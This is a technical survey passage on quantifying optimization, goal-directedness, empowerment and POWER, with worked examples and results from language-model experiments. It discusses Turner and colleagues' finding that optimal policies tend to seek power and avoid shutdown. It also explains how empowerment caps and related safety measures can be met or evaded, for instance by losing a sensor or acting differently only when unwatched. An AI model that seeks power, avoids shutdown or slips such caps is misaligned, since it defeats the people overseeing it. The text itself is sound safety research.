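Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which *Optimisation Measures* presents, gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five conditions. It starts from a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from its default regardless of any goal. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

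OP(p, a, u) = the minimum of D(p||r) over all distributions r with at least the expected utility of a

The score doesn't count any disturbance beyond the least needed to achieve the same expected utility. In the three-outcome example, the safe option moves all the probability to the middle outcome. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes also give an expected utility of 3, and are much closer to the default. Their divergence is only 0.14 bits, so that is the safe option's score. When an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, with a size equal to the least disturbance needed to bring expected utility back to the default level. The gamble scores −0.02 bits, so the measure now correctly ranks the safe option above it.

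The room-tidying robot shows a less attractive side of the measure. The room is tidy by default with probability 1/2048. If the robot succeeds 99% of the time, the closest distribution that does as well is the robot's own, and the score is

(1/2048) log₂((1/2048)/0.99) + (2047/2048) log₂((2047/2048)/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits

Almost all of this comes from the second term, which depends on the robot's 1% failure rate. If the room were tidy by default only one time in a million, the score would still be about 6.6 bits, whereas Yudkowsky's score for a tidy room would rise from 11 bits to 20. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% adds about 3.3 bits. If the robot never fails, the score is infinite.

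Someone who always turns a coin from a random side to heads, a trivial task, also scores infinitely many bits on Garrabrant's measure, but only 1 bit on Yudkowsky's. A limit on Garrabrant's measure would therefore forbid perfect reliability even at harmless tasks, while hardly distinguishing a one-in-2,000 target from a one-in-a-million target.

This result comes from the order of the distributions in the divergence. With D(r||p) instead of D(p||r), certain success at tidying the room scores 11 bits, and 99% success scores about 10.8. The distribution r with the smallest D(r||p) for a given expected utility also follows the rule that Cross and colleagues use in their railway example, with utilities as the scores. *Optimisation Measures* notes that other measures of disturbance are possible, and D(r||p) looks more useful for setting a limit.

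Neither version is convex-linear. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to switch on the robot with the 99% success rate. Convex-linearity would give half of 6.6 bits, or 3.3, but Garrabrant's measure gives about 1. Such a measure scores distributions but not single outcomes, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare to having entropy without information. Anyone using one to monitor an AI system would therefore need to estimate the probabilities of the system's results.

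The table compares the measures, taking Wentworth's as the number of bits saved relative to the default.

| Measure | Continuous | Ignores unit | Ignores zero point | Zero if expected utility is unchanged | Strictly monotonic | Convex-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share above the worst | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Wentworth | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
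| Altair, 2012 | except at zero | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Garrabrant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Several steps in a row

All these measures compare one default with one result, but many optimizers act repeatedly. Shannon required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think the most interesting direction for further work is a similar condition for optimization, but they did not develop one. One candidate they mention is that the score for going from p₁ to p₃ should equal the score from p₁ to p₂ plus the score from p₂ to p₃.

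Adding this requirement to the six conditions rules out more measures. Each step's score is c times a gain in expected utility, and the gains already add up, so the scores add up only if c is the same at every step. This means c can depend on the utility function but not on the starting distribution. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes meets the requirement, but counting standard deviations does not, because the standard deviation depends on the starting distribution. Suppose a controller on the ring first learns to bring the marble to slot 0 half the time, and then every time. The two improvements score 1.81 and 1 standard deviations, a total of 2.81, but going directly from the default to certain success scores 3.87. A developer who limited each step's score separately would underestimate the score of the whole change.

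No measure can meet both the six conditions and Shannon's condition about independent events when the total utility is the sum of the utilities from two separate tasks. If only one task improves, the joint score must equal that task's score, so the joint c must equal that task's c. The same holds for the other task, so both tasks must have the same c. But doubling the utilities in one task must halve its c without changing the other's. Yudkowsky's bits add up across independent tasks if success means hitting every target, which is one advantage over any measure that meets the six conditions. Garrabrant's measure can give two independent tasks a joint score lower than the sum of their separate scores, because there may be a way to achieve the same total gain with less disturbance.

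If moments are only ranked, their values can't be added up. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that a long run must then be summarized by something such as its worst, median or best moment. Using the best moment favors an agent that reaches a peak once, and using the worst favors one that merely prevents decline. Converting the ranking into bits makes it possible to add up the moments, perhaps giving later ones less weight, but the agent that scores best is then the one that maximizes a total reward. One commenter would never combine moments. If an agent values having done something, its memory of doing it is part of the final state, so a ranking of complete final states can already take it into account.

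## Goal-directedness: how well a goal predicts behaviour

Bits of optimization and the measures based on utility all score results. Another approach is to measure how well one could predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

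### A mouse with two choices

In the simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8. To measure how goal-directed this behaviour is, one first chooses a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal might behave at every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, one takes the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. With a single decision, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to

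e^(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse picks a side at random, and it goes to the cheese more reliably as β grows. Cross and colleagues use the same rule in their railway example, but they apply it to outcomes instead of actions.

One then finds the β that best predicts the real mouse. The policy walks towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's actual choice is

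0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72 bits

Uniform guessing would get log₂(1/2) = −1 bit, and subtracting this leaves a score of 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues give 0.19 because they use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

With several decisions, the score is the sum of the gains over guessing, so longer tasks allow higher scores. Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, so the score does not depend on the arbitrary units of utility. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, with a negative β, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect.

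Suppose the goal on the ring is slot 0 and the other slots are tied. The sighted controller scores 4 bits, while both blind controllers score exactly 0 and get no credit for reaching slot 0 by luck.

### When nobody knows the goal

Someone might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take a set of utility functions and use the score of the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

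If the set contains every utility function over the marble's final slot, a controller that always sends the marble to slot 15 scores 4 bits, the same as the sighted controller. In this example the score equals the KL divergence of the marble's final position from the uniform distribution, because each goal predicts how often the marble will end in each slot, and the best prediction matches the actual frequencies.

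This version can also measure goal-directedness before the final outcome occurs. A controller that sends the marble first to slot 15 and then to slot 0 has zero bits of optimization after one move, but the goal "slot 15" already predicts that move perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues proved more generally that if decisions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, they are at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome.

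They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind blows the agent an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The table gives the scores, in nats, of optimal policies for goals covering one to four squares.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
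|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the true goal falls overall as the goal grows, but rises again at four squares. The score for the best-fitting goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal predicts better. With one square, the best-fitting goal found scores lower than the true goal, so the search must have missed a better one. The search adjusts a neural network step by step and can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound on the best score.

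In another experiment, the agent moved at random some of the time and optimally otherwise. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting goal. With 50% random moves, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that still makes the best move at least nine times in ten. This is probably because a competent agent with this reward would almost never risk a random step beside the cliff, so even a few such steps fit the goal badly.

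### Did the policy come from a random goal?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead where a policy is likely to have come from. They compare drawing a reward function at random and optimizing for it with simply drawing a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | optimizing a random reward) / P(π | random choice)

Since nobody can go through all possible rewards, G is estimated with a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from optimization, Bayes' rule implies G = p/(1 − p), so a policy rated at 80% has a G of 4.

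On the ring, a policy is again a table of shifts. If the random reward depends only on the final slot, the best table sends the marble to the same slot from every start. There are 16 such tables, and each is the best with probability 1/16, while choosing a table at random gives any particular one with probability 1/16¹⁶. The sighted controller's G is the ratio of these probabilities, 16¹⁵, or 60 bits on a logarithmic scale. This equals its 64 bits of functional information minus the 4 bits needed to specify which slot is the goal. The constant controller's table is never the best, so its G is zero.

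But Xu and Rivera also allow rewards for individual moves. If the controller moves once and every combination of start and shift has its own random reward, all tables are equally likely to be optimal. G is then 1 for every controller, including the sighted one.

Their experiments had a similar difficulty. They generated 10,000 worlds with ten states each, in which the agent could always stay where it was. Optimized policies stayed put less often than random ones and kept more states within reach, and a simple classifier could use these differences to tell them apart. In worlds with less structure, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so there was little for a classifier to detect.

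In a more direct test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in policies trained to play a simulated taxi game, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The goal-directedness classifiers failed this test, rating the altered policies about as goal-directed as before.

The researchers also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback on one token (a word or part of a word), ten tokens or every token. Classifiers applied to the model's internal activations correctly ranked these versions by how sparse the feedback was, even on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as the counterpart of a simple reward. However, a model trained on sparse feedback does not necessarily have a goal, so the classifiers may have detected only how each version was trained.

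### Goals that are shorter than the policies they explain

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, excludes goals that merely restate a system's behaviour by charging for their complexity. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. In the form that Xu and Rivera give, Kosoy's measure of a policy's agency is

max over goals and beliefs of [K(simplest policy that does at least as well) − K(goal and beliefs)]

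A policy scores highly if its goal and beliefs can be described in far fewer bits than any program that would achieve that goal as well. The goal "do exactly what this policy does" takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so it doesn't raise the score. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

The sighted controller scores almost zero, because its rule is about as short as the goal of reaching slot 0. A comment on the agenda suggests that even very agentic programs might score low, because explicit optimization algorithms are simple. A program that tries every option and keeps the best is only slightly longer than a description of its goal, although it may take enormous computation to run. AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run, has an infinite score.

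Kosoy expects the measure to need a notion of complexity that accounts for computing resources. Nobody can calculate the current version in general, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every string, so it is more a proposal for a theory of agents than something an engineer could use.

### Tests on language models

For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether a model makes full use of its abilities:

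(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose randomly stacked towers average 15 cm, and a model can measure blocks well enough to build 17 cm towers but builds 16 cm ones. Its score is 0.5, which is its 1 cm improvement over random stacking divided by the 2 cm improvement its skill allows, rather than by the largest improvement possible. Everitt and colleagues estimated that skill from separate subtasks.

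Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models are now old, and the test covers only goals stated in the prompt. They also note that a model may not use its full abilities because training gave it a competing objective, such as finishing quickly.

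The actions a goal predicts also depend on what the system believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through grids to a goal square. It made an optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. They then decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from false beliefs, but the evidence is limited because the decoded maps were blurry and, overall, matched the model's moves less well than the real grid did.

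Unintended goals can also interfere. When Arghal and colleagues left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, inferred the same model's values from its moves, using the same exponential rule as MacDermott and colleagues but looking only one step ahead. The inferred values predicted 45.2% of the moves held out from the fitting. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the figure was only 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In three failures that the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still went that way, so poor prediction did not always mean that it lacked the relevant information.

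Preferences that predict one kind of behaviour may not predict another. Language models choose fairly consistently when asked which of two outcomes they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models their preferred outcomes in return for good essays, translations and other writing, and found that these outcomes did not act as incentives.

### Predictability, effect and safety

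A system can be perfectly predictable from a goal while changing almost nothing. Suppose the ring's machinery carries out the sighted controller's shift only once in a thousand tries and otherwise leaves the marble alone. The marble then ends in slot 0 about 6.34% of the time, compared with 6.25% by default. But the controller still chooses the best shift every time, so its goal-directedness remains 4 bits. The score drops to zero only when the shift never has an effect.

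A machine that presses buttons at random scores zero for goal-directedness even if half of the buttons cause disasters, because the measure compares the machine's behaviour with random choice, not with what would happen without the machine.

The choice of variables can reverse a result. If goals may refer only to the shift, the constant controller scores 4 bits and the sighted controller scores 0, because "shift by 3" predicts the constant controller perfectly. If goals may refer to both the starting slot and the final slot, every controller that follows a fixed table scores 4 bits. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on goals about its own text would be similarly uninformative.

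Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their examples, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour look the same. MacDermott and colleagues' measure handles this case by scoring it zero, provided that every choice has the same utility. A more serious objection is that goals can be specified in ever finer detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later. The measure can distinguish some such goals. For the sighted controller, "within two slots of slot 0" scores 1.7 bits and "slot 0" scores 4. But no score based on observed behaviour can distinguish "slot 0" from "slot 0 while someone is watching" if someone is always watching.

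As with bits of optimization, a low score for one stated goal rules out very little, and the system may behave differently in other situations. A low score for the best-fitting goal would be more reassuring if the set of goals were broad enough. On the ring, if no goal about the final slot scored more than 1 bit, the marble could not end in any one slot more than about 49% of the time. Proving such a bound on optimization requires an upper limit on the score of every goal in the set. The search that MacDermott and colleagues use for complex goals gives only a lower limit, so a low result may just mean that the search missed the best-fitting goal.

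## Empowerment: how much an agent could affect what it senses

Empowerment measures how much an agent could do, whatever its goals. It doesn't require a ranking of outcomes, as bits of optimization do, or a goal or set of goals to search, as goal-directedness does. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

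Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. An agent carries out a sequence of n actions, A, which it chooses in advance, and its sensors then give a reading, S. Its n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from A to S:

E = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

Here p(a) is the probability of each action sequence. To find out how S depends on A, one has to set the actions, not just observe them. There is mutual information between open umbrellas and wet pavements because people open umbrellas when it rains, but opening an umbrella on a dry day does not wet the pavement.

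The definition needs the maximum over p(a). Suppose an agent has 100 buttons, and 99 turn a lamp red while one turns it green. If the agent presses buttons uniformly at random, the lamp is green 1% of the time, and the mutual information between button and colour is only about 0.08 bits. But the agent can produce either colour whenever it likes. If it presses the green button half the time, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, which is the agent's empowerment. More generally, when there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates this result for sequences of actions.

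### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With noise, different actions can lead to the same reading, so counting readings no longer works. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from a guess at p(a), usually that all action sequences are equally likely, and repeats three steps:

1. Average the outcome distributions of all the actions, weighted by p(a), to get the overall distribution of readings.
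2. For each action, calculate d(a), the KL divergence of that action's outcome distribution from the overall one. Actions with distinctive results get a high d(a).
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The average of d(a) under the current p(a) is the current estimate of empowerment. The algorithm stops when this estimate hardly changes from one round to the next.

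With the 100 buttons, the odd one starts with d = log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits and each of the others with log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.014 bits. Step 3 multiplies the odd button's probability of 0.01 by 100, which gives 1. It divides the other 99 buttons' total probability of 0.99 by 0.99, which also gives 1. After rescaling, the odd button has probability one half, and the estimate is already 1 bit.

Noisy channels usually take more rounds. Suppose an agent can leave a lamp off or press a faulty switch that turns it on half the time. Choosing both actions equally often conveys 0.31 bits. Pressing has the less predictable result, so the algorithm gradually lowers the probability of pressing from 0.5 to 0.4, where the estimate settles at 0.32 bits. Both actions then have the same d(a), so further rounds change nothing. The initial guess must give every action some probability, because a probability of zero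 stays zero when multiplied.

### Options on the ring

On the ring, all three controllers have an empowerment of 4 bits if their sensor reports the marble's final slot. From any known starting slot, the 16 possible shifts lead to 16 different slots. Even the constant controller has 4 bits, because the maximum covers shifts it could choose but never does.

If the sensor reports only which half of the ring holds the marble, the controller can bring about just two readings, so its empowerment is 1 bit, even though the marble moves exactly as before. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, proves that an agent's control over the world can exceed the control visible on its sensor by at most the uncertainty that the sensor leaves. Here the difference is 3 bits. Knowing the half leaves eight possible slots, which is also 3 bits of uncertainty, so the example reaches the limit.

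Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about the marble's starting position. If it knows nothing, empowerment is zero, because every shift leaves the marble equally likely to be anywhere. If it knows only which half of the ring the marble starts in, it can choose which half the marble ends in by shifting 0 or 8 slots, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues note that knowing more about the current state never lowers average empowerment.

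One can also measure the influence an agent exerts with its actual way of choosing actions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "effective empowerment" and the maximum possible influence "potential empowerment". The table gives both for a known starting slot and a sensor that reports the exact final slot.

| Controller | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment |
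|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Sighted | 4 bits | 0 bits |

The sighted controller scores 0 because it would choose only one shift from each start, so its actions have no variation that could affect where the marble ends. The random controller scores 4 because its shift is unpredictable and fully determines where the marble ends. Neither version of empowerment identifies the controller that steers towards slot 0.

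### Mazes, boxes and pendulums

Researchers often use empowerment to drive behaviour by having an agent move towards the nearby state with the highest empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues first calculated it for a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent could step north, south, east or west, or stay put. Salge and colleagues report that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, where the agent could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. Although the calculation covers only five steps, squares with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to all the other squares in the maze.

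In another experiment, a box sat in the middle of an open grid. If the agent could both push and see the box, empowerment was higher near it, because the agent could change the box's position as well as its own. If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. If the box was fixed, empowerment was lower near it because it got in the way, whether or not the agent could see it.

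Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, with one passenger to collect and deliver. Three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it rose where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was aboard, at the destination, because picking up and dropping off give the taxi extra ways to change its situation. The taxi has to reach these same places to make a delivery, although the calculation included no reward for deliveries.

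Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) found in *Efficient Empowerment* that empowerment is highest when a pendulum stands upright and still. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore swings the pendulum up and balances it, even though nobody set that as the goal.

Salge and colleagues connect these results to the hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive. They also point out that an empowerment-driven agent will not seek a goal state with low empowerment. For example, if such a robot had to plug itself in at the end of a narrow corridor, it would tend to stay in the open instead.

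The results also depend on the horizon n. With one-step empowerment, an agent in a small room can score as highly as one in an open field, because neither has a wall beside it. With 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach every square from anywhere, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to move. A sensor that records every past action also makes empowerment equal everywhere, because every action sequence produces a different reading. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since all-knowing, all-powerful agents see no difference between places.

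### Estimating empowerment in large systems

Longer horizons also take more computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each additional step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps but about 95 trillion of twenty. One shortcut is to keep only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extend those from where they end.

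With continuous quantities such as angles and speeds but no noise, every slightly different push leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is as high as the number of actions allows. Researchers therefore assume some noise. *C-STEP* (2026) shows that the assumed amount shifts the empowerment of every state equally, so it does not affect which state scores highest. That ranking is enough for balancing a pendulum, but a limit set in bits would depend on the assumed noise. For a single continuous quantity, halving the noise adds one bit to every state's empowerment.

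Jung and colleagues estimated the integrals by random sampling and had the agent learn how its actions affect the world. Karl and colleagues replaced Blahut–Arimoto with a faster method that treats actions and outcomes as normally distributed, but they tested it only on the simulated pendulum.

Ji and colleagues estimate empowerment from skills, which are learned behaviors that can respond to what the agent observes. A classifier predicts which skill the agent used from the starting state and a later state. If it can perfectly distinguish eight equally likely skills, the choice of skill conveys 3 bits, so the agent's empowerment is at least 3 bits. A second policy then steers the agent toward states from which it has many distinguishable skills. In Crafter, a survival game, agents trained this way learned to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

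For this game, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over what the agent was carrying. If they had included health or hunger, an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to injure itself, because full control over a variable includes the ability to make it worse. Their agents behaved sensibly partly because the researchers had decided which variables were worth controlling.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, an estimator for agents built on language models. EELMA converts text into lists of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same observation. It then measures how much better one can predict a later observation when one knows the agent's action. The average improvement is an estimate of effective empowerment.

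Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of small games in which they could calculate effective empowerment directly. On a 5-by-5 grid, a language model had very low empowerment when fixed boxes enclosed it, more when there was a way out, and the most when it could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, the model had more empowerment when the disks were spread out than when they were stacked on one rod. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculations was between 0.80 and 0.94. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. They also report that empowerment correlated strongly with performance on web browsing and tool use, and propose empowerment as a measure of general capability that doesn't require hand-made goals.

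The correlation depends on varied goals. In the games, the researchers drew a new goal at random for each attempt, so a capable model had to act differently from one attempt to the next. A model that always had the same goal and made the same best move would have zero effective empowerment, like the sighted controller, so a low estimate does not show that an agent is weak.

### POWER: average success over many goals

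Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure an agent's options by what they are worth. They imagine that the agent could have any of many reward functions, and that it would act optimally for whichever one it had. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, R) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards under reward function R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

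Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent gets 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With k such options, its POWER is k/(k + 1). A controller that sees the marble and can move it to any of the 16 slots on every turn has a POWER of 16/17, or about 0.94.

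Losing half the slots lowers this only to 8/9, or about 0.89, while going from two options to one lowers it from 0.67 to 0.5. Empowerment falls by one bit in both cases. POWER therefore better reflects that losing one's last alternative is usually worse than losing eight options of sixteen.

POWER also uses a discount rate instead of a fixed horizon of n steps. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the number of reachable states depends on whether n is odd or even, so empowerment never converges as n grows. They also compare two environments with equal empowerment at every horizon. In the first, the agent's first choice determines where it can go later, while in the second it can make the two choices separately. POWER is higher in the second. They acknowledge that one could adapt empowerment to such cases by measuring control over whole trajectories.

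Their main result is that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" means that for any reward function, if one shuffles which states get which rewards, at least half of the shuffled versions favour the option with more possibilities. In one position from the video game Pac-Man, going left kills the player, while other moves can lead to thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should not go left. The same reasoning applies to avoiding shutdown.

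The theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues caution that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Even under these assumptions, an action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal for a third of reward functions, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for the other two thirds.

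Both measures can also overstate what an agent can do. For example, some choice of lottery numbers wins the jackpot, but nobody can win at will. Turner and colleagues offer a version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent knows about. This version is more realistic, but using it requires knowing which policies those are.

### Influence over things that don't matter

POWER averages over reward functions, most of which nobody would ever have. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure based on goals that a person might hold. For each goal, one estimates the chance that the person would attain it if they tried. The person's individual power is the logarithm of the sum of these chances, each first raised to an exponent that favors goals the person can attain reliably. A person who can put the marble in any of the 16 slots has an individual power of log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

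In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a relationship between individual power and empowerment. It goes through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

Empowerment sets an upper limit on how much information events carry about a person's goal, because the goal influences events only through the person's actions. The full proof uses directed information, which counts only influence that runs forward in time. Individual power sets a lower limit, because when people reliably get what they want, their goals are easy to guess from what happens. For example, a person might have one of two equally likely goals and a 0.9 probability of attaining whichever it is. An observer who guesses that the goal was whatever the person attained is right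 at least 90% of the time, so the events must carry at least 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits of information about the goal. The lower limit assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them.

A value further along the chain can be high even when the values before it are low. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person with four possible goals and a robot that can set up either of two control panels. The first panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. On each of three turns, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment but no way to attain any goal. The second panel lets the person attain every goal but gives only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would choose the first panel.

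Csaky found the same problem with an agent that maximizes its own empowerment. The agent could either learn a hidden 4-bit fact that its task depended on or set an irrelevant 8-bit display. It chose the display and then succeeded at the task one time in 16, no better than guessing.

An agent can also have high goal revelation and never get what it wants. Suppose somebody rewires the ring so that the marble always lands one slot past the one the person intends, and the person doesn't correct for it. The final slot still reveals the person's goal perfectly, and empowerment is still 4 bits, but the marble never lands where the person wants it.

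Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then simulated 50,000 states in random environments without irrelevant switches or rewired controls. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The measures rose and fell together, but the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 58% of the environments, which had 50 states each. Agreement could be worse in practice, since these environments excluded the known problems.

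### Capping an AI's empowerment

Capping an AI's empowerment is one possible safety measure, and in simple cases it limits optimization. If a controller can shift the marble only 0 or 8 slots, its empowerment is 1 bit. Even if it sees the marble, it can reach slot 0 from only two of the 16 starts, so its chance of success is 1/8, twice the default.

But suppose the controller has a single button that sends the marble to slot 0 from anywhere. It can press the button or leave the marble alone, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit, yet it can achieve the full 4 bits of optimization every time. Likewise, an AI that can only destroy a city or do nothing has at most 1 bit of empowerment. Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, not how unlikely or harmful they are. Limits on the bandwidth of an AI's outputs have the same weakness.

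The choice of sensor is another weak point. If the cap applies to what the AI senses, the AI can meet it by losing a sensor, as with the box that the agent could push but not see. A cap should cover the states of the world that people care about, whether or not the AI can sense them. The horizon also has to be long enough to include the results of slow plans, which takes much more computation.

There is also no practical way yet to verify such a cap for a complex system. Ji and colleagues' skill-based estimate is a lower bound, so a low value may mean only that training missed some of what the agent could do. Song and colleagues' estimate can be too high or too low, and it leaves out abilities that the agent isn't using.

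*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) also accounts for the energy an agent uses to act. It recommends reporting a curve of the most information an agent can convey at each average energy use. Suppose that moving the marble takes one joule per slot. Using all 16 shifts equally often takes 7.5 joules on average and conveys 4 bits. With an average of 1 joule, the agent can still convey about 2 bits by choosing short shifts more often. Halving an AI's empowerment may therefore require cutting its energy by much more than half.

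Dividing the bits by the joules can be misleading, because leaving the marble where it is uses no energy and still conveys information. With energy capped at 0.01 joules, the controller achieves about 8 bits per joule but only 0.08 bits in total. Thermodynamics is little help in choosing the cap, since Takahashi and Hayashi put the thermodynamic limit on the order of 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. A useful cap has to be based on how much energy the machine's own actions use.

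A different approach is to penalize changes in an AI's abilities. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed such a method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and compare how well it could achieve each one after an action and after doing nothing. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for action a in state s is

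average over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the value that the agent could still obtain if it switched to goal i. The bars mean that losses count as well as gains. The agent subtracts this penalty from its reward, with a weight that the designer chooses.

On the ring, let the auxiliary goals be the 16 slots, and let each ability be the chance that the controller could put the marble in that slot on its next turn. When the sighted controller moves the marble to slot 0, it can still move the marble to any slot on its next turn, so the penalty is zero. If the controller also jams the ring so that the marble stays in slot 0 permanently, it can no longer move the marble to the other 15 slots, and the penalty is 15/16.

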